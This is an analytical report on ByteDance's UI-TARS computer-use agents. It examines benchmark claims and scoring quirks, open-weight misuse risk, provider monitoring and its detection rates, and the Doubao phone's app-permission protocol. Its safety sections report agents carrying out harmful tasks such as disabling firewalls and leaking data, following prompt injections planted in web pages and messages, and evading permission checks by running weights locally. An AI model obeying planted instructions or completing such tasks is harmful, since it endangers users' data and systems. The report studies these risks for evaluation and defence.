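For UI-TARS at 50 steps, the standard error is √(0.246 × 0.754 / 369), or about 2.2 points. Claude's score has a similar error, and the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points, which is larger than UI-TARS's lead at 50 steps. The 7.8-point lead at 15 steps is 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. These estimates are rough, and the true errors should be somewhat smaller because both systems attempted the same tasks and ByteDance averaged three runs.

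In April all three systems had a limit of 100 steps. The full UI-TARS-1.5 also beat the previous best on the model card, a score of 38.1 with 200 steps. But the card's comparison of ByteDance's own models lists the 72B model's score of 24.6 with 50 steps next to the full model's 42.5 with 100, and does not mention that the step limits differ.

### Points for running out of steps

Some OSWorld tasks are deliberately impossible, typically because the application lacks the feature the instruction asks for. The correct response is to report that the task can't be done. The first UI-TARS has no action for reporting this, so Qin and colleagues counted an attempt as an answer of "infeasible" if the model output CallUser() or never output Finished().

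Giving credit for asking for help is reasonable, since that is close to reporting a problem. Giving credit for running out of steps is harder to defend, because a model that clicks aimlessly until then gets full marks on an impossible task.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that about 8% of the tasks (about 30 of 369) are impossible by design, so the rule can add at most 8 points. On every other task, a verdict of "infeasible" earns nothing, so a model that does the job but leaves out Finished() can lose the point.

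UI-TARS-72B's score of 24.6% is about 91 tasks. If the rule accounts for as many as 30 of those, the most it could, the model solved 61 of the 339 possible tasks, or 18%. The true effect is probably smaller, because some of the 30 attempts will have ended with a mistaken Finished(). The paper doesn't report how many did, and it describes the rule only for its own model. Ten tasks credited through the rule would account for the whole 50-step lead over Claude, if Claude's score had no similar help.

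Under this rule, an agent that called the user at the first step of every task would score about 8%. GPT-4o, working alone, scores 5.0% in the same paper.

### Games, hard searches and a number that changed

ByteDance's widest margin over its rivals in September was in games. The 15 games come from ByteDance's own pool, and the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes them as a test of in-domain performance, meaning performance on the kind of material the model trained on. The report does not indicate that the OpenAI and Anthropic agents had practised on them. The result shows that practice on these games works, but it is poor evidence that UI-TARS-2 is the better player in general.

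A fairer test is LMGame-Bench, a set of six well-known games from outside ByteDance. Operator and Claude's computer-use agent aren't in that comparison, but OpenAI's general model o3 is:

| Game | UI-TARS-2 | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 1783.2 | 1955.0 |
| Tetris | 16.0 | 31.0 |
| 2048 | 117.1 | 128.2 |
| Candy Crush | 163.2 | 106.0 |
| Ace Attorney | 7.0 | 8.0 |

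UI-TARS-2 lost five of the six games, some narrowly. ByteDance calls this "competitive", which is fair for most of them but not for Tetris or Sokoban.

The game scores from April need even more care, because ByteDance Seed chose the 14 games from poki.com and set the highest score in each to 100. UI-TARS-1.5 scored 100 in 13 of them, which means only that it beat the two other agents. One of those games, Free-the-key, was also in the September suite, where a human scored 5.54 and UI-TARS-2 scored 0.70.

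UI-TARS-2 scores much higher on BrowseComp, whose questions take many linked searches to answer, when it can use the GUI-SDK tools. With clicks alone, it answered 7.0% of the English questions, fewer than Claude 4 Sonnet (14.7%), Claude 4 Opus (18.8%) or o3 (49.7%). With the tools, it answered 29.6%, more than both Claude models but still far fewer than o3. On the Chinese version, the tools raised its score from 32.1% to 50.5%. It therefore matters whether a quoted UI-TARS-2 score used these tools. ByteDance marks the scores that did, and the 47.5 on OSWorld and 88.2 on Online-Mind2Web are unmarked.

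ByteDance gave the first UI-TARS a score of 46.6% on AndroidWorld in the January paper but 44.6% in the September report, without explaining the change. The test has 116 tasks, so 54 successes give 46.6%, but no whole number of successes gives 44.6%. The later figure is either an average of several runs or a typo. The difference is about two tasks and doesn't change any of the comparisons here.

### What an OSWorld score measures

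OSWorld can run on Windows and macOS, but Epoch AI found that every task uses Ubuntu, a version of Linux, mostly with free applications such as LibreOffice. Most tasks are simple and take fewer than ten actions. A typical one is to copy the last two slides in a presentation.

About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, where the user types commands, and in another 30% a script can replace much of the clicking. An agent that writes code well can therefore score highly without being good with a mouse. Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, such as a wrong reference answer. In many others, the hard part was working out what the instruction meant.

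*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that each task has one fixed starting state, goal and checking script. A developer can therefore tune an agent to the tasks, on purpose or not, and its score will rise faster than its general ability.

However, the websites that some tasks rely on change. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), by OSWorld's makers at the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab, describes the consequences. Sites added CAPTCHAs, blocked automated visitors or changed their layout, and tasks that had once worked became impossible. Some scripts rejected correct solutions. Teams responded by keeping their own modified copies of the test, sometimes to get higher scores, until results from different companies were no longer comparable. About ten people spent two months fixing more than 300 reported problems, with feedback from ByteDance, OpenAI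 and Anthropic. The repaired test, OSWorld-Verified, came out in July 2025.

### Re-runs on the repaired test

XLANG Lab publishes results for OSWorld-Verified after running an agent itself or, for institutions it trusts, examining their records. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* reproduces the official list, which includes these success rates:

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
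| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 24.0 | 25.8 | 27.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.5 | 27.3 | 27.4 |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 26.0 | 31.3 | 30.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1 | 35.8 | 35.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 31.2 | 43.9 | 41.4 |
| UI-TARS-2 | – | – | 53.1 |

Retesting supports ByteDance's figures for its downloadable models. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 27.4, compared with 27.5 on its model card, although its two runs had a standard deviation of 2.2 points and the test had changed since ByteDance reported its figure.

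The rivals' scores changed more. On the repaired test, Claude 3.7 scores 35.6 with 100 steps, up from 28 in ByteDance's April table, while OpenAI's model scores 30.5, down from 36.4. This puts Claude 3.7 ahead of OpenAI's model, reversing the order in ByteDance's table. The list has no entry for the full UI-TARS-1.5 by name. The closest is UI-TARS-250705, apparently a version from July 2025, which scores 41.8. If that is a fair stand-in, ByteDance's best model did beat Claude 3.7, but by about 6 points rather than the 14.5 ByteDance announced.

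More steps again helped Claude more than the downloadable UI-TARS models. Between 15 and 50 steps, Claude 3.7 gained 8.7 points and UI-TARS-1.5-7B gained 2.8. The downloadable 7B model had almost stopped improving by step 50, although ByteDance Seed had promoted UI-TARS-1.5 as improving with more steps. That may still be true of the full model.

ByteDance's September table, which gave no step budgets, seems to combine results from two versions of OSWorld in one column. Claude 4 Sonnet's 43.9 matches its 50-step score on the repaired test in the official list. The older UI-TARS models' scores are from before the repair, 24.6 with 50 steps and 42.5 with 100.

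Even so, its main claim held up in October 2025, when UI-TARS-2 scored 53.1 on the repaired test, above the 47.5 ByteDance had reported and 9 points above Claude 4 Sonnet's best result. UI-TARS-2 led Anthropic's models only briefly. ByteDance announced it on 4 September, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released within the month, scored 62.9 in its official run.

### What users preferred

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on tasks that users chose, instead of fixed tasks with checking scripts. A user typed a task, two anonymous agents attempted it on identical cloud computers, and the user judged whether each had succeeded and which was better. After filtering, the study had 2,201 votes from 1,058 people on 12 agents.

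| Agent | Rating | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 49.9% |
| Operator | 1064 | 37.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1023 | 35.8% |

As in chess, the difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. UI-TARS-1.5 is 28 points above Operator, which gives it an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−28/400)), or 54%. Claude Sonnet 4 is 75 points above UI-TARS-1.5 and should beat it 61% of the time.

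This result is the best independent evidence for ByteDance's April claim to have beaten Operator, because ByteDance chose neither the tasks nor the judges. But users rated Claude 3.7 higher than UI-TARS-1.5, which is evidence against ByteDance's claim to have beaten Claude as well. Wang and colleagues list UI-TARS-1.5 among the proprietary agents, so they presumably tested the full model, and the result can't be credited to the free one.

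They also sorted 1,000 of the tasks by whether each resembled those in OSWorld, and UI-TARS-1.5 ranked higher on the ones that did. This fits the worry about fixed tests, though it could also mean ByteDance trained its model on the same common office applications that OSWorld uses.

### Where things stand in late 2026

UI-TARS-2 scored 53.1 on OSWorld-Verified, and other models have since scored much higher. ByteDance's own Seed-1.8, a general model that wasn't built only for operating screens, scored 61.9 in December 2025. In the August 2026 edition of Yutori's list, Claude Fable 5 has 86.0 and Claude Opus 5 has 83.4. People scored about 72% on the original test, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*.

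By October 2026, Steel.dev had Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max in first place with 86.1, followed by three Claude models between 85.0 and 85.4. These differences are well within the uncertainty of a test with about 360 tasks, so the four models are effectively tied.

Most of the leaders are general models, which weakens the case for a separate model family like UI-TARS. Exceptions include Holo3-35B-A3B, a specialised model from the French company H Company, which scored 80.4. The highest score on the official list, 90.2, belongs to Intelligence-Indeed Agent, an agent framework that can also run code. Qin and colleagues expected native models to replace such frameworks, but that hasn't happened on this test.

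Open models have improved just as quickly. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro has the highest score on Steel.dev's board among models with a public repository, at 82.0, three times UI-TARS-1.5-7B's 27.3. Alibaba has published weights for a related version of Qwen3.8, but Steel.dev notes that they handle only text, so they can't read a screenshot. EvoCUA-8B, from the Chinese company Meituan, is close to UI-TARS-1.5-7B in size and scored 46.1 with 50 steps in January 2026.

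Scores on the original OSWorld are now too high to separate the best agents, and XLANG Lab has built a harder successor, OSWorld 2.0. Epoch AI reports that its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. Claude Opus 5 leads Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. It completes 44.3% of the tasks in full and passes 77.7% of the intermediate checks, so it often does most of a long job but gets part of it wrong.

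## Open weights, phones and misuse

The scores so far show how often an agent finishes a harmless task. An agent that can fill in one form for its owner can also fill in thousands of fraudulent ones, and computer use brings three different risks:

- **Misuse:** the user wants to do harm, for example through fraud, fake accounts or mass spam.
- **Planted instructions:** someone else puts text on a web page or in an email, and the agent treats it as an order. This is also called prompt injection.
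- **Mistakes:** nobody intends harm, but the agent deletes the wrong file or sends the wrong message with the user's permissions.

Open weights matter most for misuse, because a fraudster will want to remove the safeguards that someone worried about planted instructions or mistakes will want to keep.

### What a company can do when it runs the agent

OpenAI and Anthropic run their agents' models on servers they control, so every request passes through their systems. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes several layers of protection: the model refuses high-risk tasks and asks the user to confirm critical actions, and monitoring systems look for threats. When OpenAI moved Operator to its o3 model, it added training data on when to refuse and when to ask. In OpenAI's tests, the confirmation rate rose from 92% to 94%, and it was 100% for financial transactions.

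Before launching computer use, Anthropic found that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company responded with new detection methods and the option to switch the tool off for accounts that show signs of misuse.

Detection is difficult because a single action rarely reveals fraud. *Monitoring Computer Use via Hierarchical Summarization* gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or using fake clicks to defraud advertisers. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, therefore have a model summarise individual interactions and then combine the summaries into an overview of use. The method needs access to many sessions, which the company running the service has.

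Monitoring also misses many harmful tasks. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), language models watched agents carry out harmful computer tasks and caught 77% of them on average. They usually caught fewer when they could see only the agent's actions, not its reasoning. Summaries of the kind Anthropic uses improved detection by up to 13%. These figures don't include false alarms on innocent sessions, which matter for a service with many users.

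A company that hosts its model has a chance to notice criminals using it, though hosting doesn't keep them away. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including scams and fraud. Anthropic says it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared information with authorities where appropriate.

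Most of these protections depend on who runs the model:

| Safeguard | Mainly protects against | With downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts the company can suspend | Misuse | Gone |
| Monitoring across many sessions | Misuse | Gone |
| Refusals trained into the model | Misuse | Still there, but the user can retrain the model |
| Confirmation before critical actions | Planted instructions, mistakes | Up to the user and the program |

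Confirmation prompts do little against misuse because a fraudster will simply confirm. The model's CallUser() action has the same limit.

Using free software doesn't always free people from the model provider's control. Someone who connects Agent TARS to Claude needs an access key from Anthropic, and Anthropic can cancel it. ByteDance can likewise cut off customers who use the version on its cloud. Only people who run the weights themselves avoid this control, and if they rent the hardware, its owner can still shut them out.

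### ByteDance's own warning

ByteDance lists misuse first among the limitations of UI-TARS-1.5. It says the model can get past authentication challenges such as CAPTCHAs and "could potentially be misused for unauthorized access or automation of protected content". CAPTCHAs are one of websites' main defences against mass sign-ups.

As a remedy, ByteDance says that "extensive internal safety evaluations are underway". The same page announces the open release of the 7B model, so people could download it before ByteDance had finished testing. The page gives no results. Evaluations reduce risk only if somebody acts on the findings, and ByteDance cannot change copies that people have already downloaded.

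Developers of AI agents often publish little about safety. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues examined public documents up to the end of 2025 on 30 widely used agents, including Agent TARS, and found no internal safety results for 25 of them. Only four products had a safety document about the agent itself, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Among the five Chinese developers, only Z.ai had published a safety framework. Two native speakers checked the Chinese documents, but companies may have policies they don't publish.

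The index lists known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents, and Agent TARS isn't one of them. Its absence is only weak evidence that nobody has misused ByteDance's software. Anthropic can find misuse of Claude because it sees the traffic, but no company sees what people do with UI-TARS on their own machines. The public would learn that a fraud involved UI-TARS only if a victim or investigator identified the model.

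### How UI-TARS behaves when the task is harmful

Tian and colleagues built a test called CUAHarm, which includes 52 harmful tasks on a Linux computer, such as disabling a firewall or leaking confidential data. The agents worked in a sealed test environment, with a default limit of 15 steps. As in OSWorld, a script checked the final state of the machine, so an agent got no credit for merely agreeing to help. The general models attempted the tasks twice, once through the screen and once by typing commands in a terminal. These are some of the results, in percent:

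| Agent | Completed through the screen | Refused through the screen | Completed in a terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.3 | 3.9 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5 | 0.0 | 90.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.8 | 23.1 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 59.6 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.3 | 23.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 80.8 |

UI-TARS-1.5 completed 22 tasks and refused two. It failed the other 28 without refusing, so its main limit was lack of skill. A more capable model with the same refusal training would probably do more damage.

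Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, completed 59.6% of the harmful terminal tasks and 82.7% of the harmless versions, none of which it refused. Its refusals therefore prevented a good part of the harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, hardly refused anything, so a hosted model isn't necessarily more cautious than a downloadable one.

UI-TARS-1.5 refused 16 of 52 harmful requests of the kind people send to chatbots, such as writing fake news. It hardly ever refused when the harmful request involved actions on a computer. Several hosted models also refused less often as agents, though the drop was smaller. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, refused 96% of these requests as a chatbot and 79% as an agent.

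In CUAHarm, each agent had one attempt per task, and with 52 tasks the standard error of UI-TARS's score is about seven points. Tian and colleagues describe UI-TARS-1.5 as an agent framework and don't say which size they ran, so it's unclear whether the result applies to the free 7B model. The seven task categories include stealing credentials and tampering with data but not fraud or mass automation on websites, so CUAHarm provides little evidence about the misuse that ByteDance's CAPTCHA warning suggests.

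*MirrorGuard* (2026) reports a second test of UI-TARS-1.5, on OS-Harm, which has separate groups of tasks for misuse, planted instructions and misbehaviour by the agent. Without added protection, the model acted safely in only 36% of the misuse tasks, but it completed no tasks in any of the three groups, which suggests that it barely worked in this set-up. The model rarely refused in either study, but the results differ on how much harm it can do.

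*MirrorGuard* also reports that a safety prompt raised the share of safe behaviour in the misuse tasks from 36% to 78%, and that a guard correcting the agent's reasoning raised it to 96%. A company that builds a product on UI-TARS could use either, but a fraudster would leave them out.

### Planted instructions and mistakes

*VPI-Bench* (2025) planted malicious instructions in imitations of well-known websites and gave the agent an innocent task there. The first-generation UI-TARS 7B tried to follow the planted instructions in 79% of cases on a shopping page and 70% in a messaging app. It never succeeded, but a more capable model might. In one example, a message asked for the user's bank account number. The model wrote that it should check the user's notes for the number, but it kept opening other messages and never looked.

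Hosted agents are vulnerable too. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes attacks on seven models across 1,024 tasks. The original planted text worked in at most 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise it up to 64 times in response to the agent, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. Those five included hosted models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro as well as the open DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2.

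Open weights do give this kind of attacker one advantage. Someone who wants to attack users of UI-TARS can practise on a private copy for as long as they like, while repeated attempts against a hosted model leave traces that its provider may notice.

An agent can cause harm by failing to connect what it sees on different screens. For example, it might see on one screen that a customer has opted out of emails, then add that customer to a mailing list on another. *SEAM* (2026) tested 11 models on 3,000 cases in which the harm arises only from the combination of screens. Models that refused to carry out a harm stated in the instruction often went ahead when they had to infer it themselves. The proprietary models that avoided the harm did so largely by doing less, which also makes an agent less useful. Running a model locally doesn't cause or fix this problem.

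### For and against publishing the weights

Critics of open release can point out that ByteDance can't take the model back. Third parties have already uploaded at least two copies to Hugging Face, including the one on the *UI-TARS-1.5-7B* page. If the unfinished safety evaluations had turned up a serious problem, deleting the official files would not have removed those copies.

Critics also point out that users can train a model's safeguards away. Outsiders have already retrained the 7B model to raise its OSWorld score, and the same methods could train it to obey harmful requests. Such retraining would add little risk here, though, because the model refuses only two of 52 harmful tasks to begin with.

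The low cost of each attempt is a stronger concern. At the 8 cents per web task that Microsoft measured for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a scheme that works once in five attempts costs 40 cents per success, and no provider monitors the number of attempts. A model with a low benchmark score is therefore more useful for mass abuse than for a single difficult attack. Failed attempts still carry some risk for the criminal, since a website can block an account or address that behaves strangely.

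Supporters of release can reply that criminals already have scripts and other open models. CUAHarm's results give this some support. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2, whose weights are also public, completed 65% and 81% of the harmful tasks by typing commands, while UI-TARS completed 42%. UI-TARS added little for criminals attacking a computer they can already operate.

That comparison doesn't settle the question for websites and phone apps, where there is often no terminal. The same two open models scored only 17% and 14% when working through the screen, so UI-TARS did offer something new in 2025. A model working from screenshots can also handle layout changes and CAPTCHAs, which break ordinary scripts. None of these studies compared a fraudster using scripts with one using UI-TARS, which would be the most direct test of the added risk.

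By late 2026, newer open models scored far higher than UI-TARS, so withdrawing it would now achieve little. But this doesn't show that releasing the newer models was harmless, and as open models improve, developers can no longer excuse a release by saying the model is too weak to matter.

The privacy benefit is real, but only for people who run the model on their own hardware.

The benefit to research is easier to document. *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) builds on the UI-TARS software and its list of actions to create agents that explore an interface and rate how easy it is to use. In the *VPI-Bench* experiment, outsiders ran a safety test on the downloadable weights. Researchers can also test hosted models, as several of these studies did, but they can't retrain them freely, and the provider can replace a model before anyone repeats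 the experiment.

### The Doubao phone and the apps that refused it

ByteDance's most visible product of this kind is an assistant built into phones, and it shows how much control a company keeps when it runs the agent itself. On the UI-TARS page, ByteDance says it hopes the technology will let its chatbot, Doubao, do more complex tasks. According to a report carried by the news site 36Kr, the phone assistant ran a closed version of UI-TARS. Coverage of the consumer launch doesn't name the model, so the connection is plausible but unconfirmed.

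The assistant first appeared in December 2025 on the M153, a prototype phone from Nubia, which is owned by the Chinese manufacturer ZTE. It could order food, call a taxi or compare prices by operating other companies' apps. *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车* (闫, 2026), an article in the magazine *China Entrepreneur*, reports that the phone sold tens of thousands of units and that WeChat, Alipay and several games soon blocked the assistant. According to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026), users said WeChat closed unexpectedly when the assistant ran it, but a WeChat representative said the company had taken no specific action and that the assistant might have triggered existing security controls.

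ByteDance released a consumer version of Doubao Phone Assistant on 14 September 2026. Phone control was still in beta and came with a set of rules called the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), according to TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026). The first phone with this version, Nubia's NaviX Ultra, went on sale two days later.

SAEP lets an app's developer specify what the assistant may do. According to 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026), a developer can forbid all operations or only certain ones, such as taking screenshots, simulating input or changing content. Before each action, the software checks the agent's identity, the phone's security rules, the app's declaration and the user's permission. The phone's system enforces the result, so the limits don't depend only on the model following instructions. A log records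 the agent's requests and their results.

For the first 30 days, the assistant operated only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps and apps whose developers had explicitly agreed. 闫 describes owners of the older M153 who had got used to ordering taxis and food by voice and suddenly could not. After the 30 days, ByteDance began treating a developer's silence as permission. It is gradually opening more apps, though developers can still refuse at any time.

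By mid-October, 151 apps had refused to let ByteDance's assistant operate them. Yicai Global links 65 of them to Tencent, 23 to Alibaba, 14 to Kuaishou and 11 to Meituan, which together account for three quarters of the list. The list includes WeChat, Taobao and Alipay, as well as banks, the three big telecom operators and rival AI apps such as DeepSeek and Kimi. It gives no reasons. Banks have an obvious security reason to keep agents out, while Tencent and Alibaba also compete with ByteDance and may not want its assistant between them and their customers. In *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission*, Hsiao (2026) concludes that the obstacle is now getting permission from apps rather than building a model that can operate a phone.

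Several Chinese legal scholars think the apps shouldn't have this veto. 闫 quotes Ge Jiangqiu of Fudan University, who rejects "double authorisation" by both user and platform. Ge regards the agent as an assistant that acts for the user, who therefore bears the legal consequences. Zhai Wei of East China University of Political Science and Law argues that if people have the right to move their data between apps, a platform shouldn't be able to require its own permission as well. Wu Peicheng of Zhejiang University adds that double authorisation would restrict users and raise costs for the whole industry.

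The article is friendly to ByteDance and quotes no scholar who disagrees, but there are objections. A WeChat conversation contains messages from people who never agreed to let an agent read them. The user's consent also doesn't prevent misuse, since a fraudster consents to everything the agent does. Making the user responsible helps only if someone can identify the user afterwards.

SAEP can't solve that problem, because it applies only to ByteDance's assistant on particular phones. Someone who runs UI-TARS-1.5-7B on a computer and connects it to a phone bypasses ByteDance's permission check. ByteDance supplies a prompt template for operating phones with the downloadable model, and the weights contain no check against the list of 151 apps.

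Apps and websites therefore have to rely on their own defences, such as watching for unusual behaviour or demanding proof of identity. They could also admit only agents that identify themselves. Staufer and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 products that signed its web requests cryptographically, which lets a site verify where they come from. A criminal using downloaded weights would not sign requests, so a site would have to block all unsigned agents, including those of honest people who run UI-TARS at home to keep their screens private.
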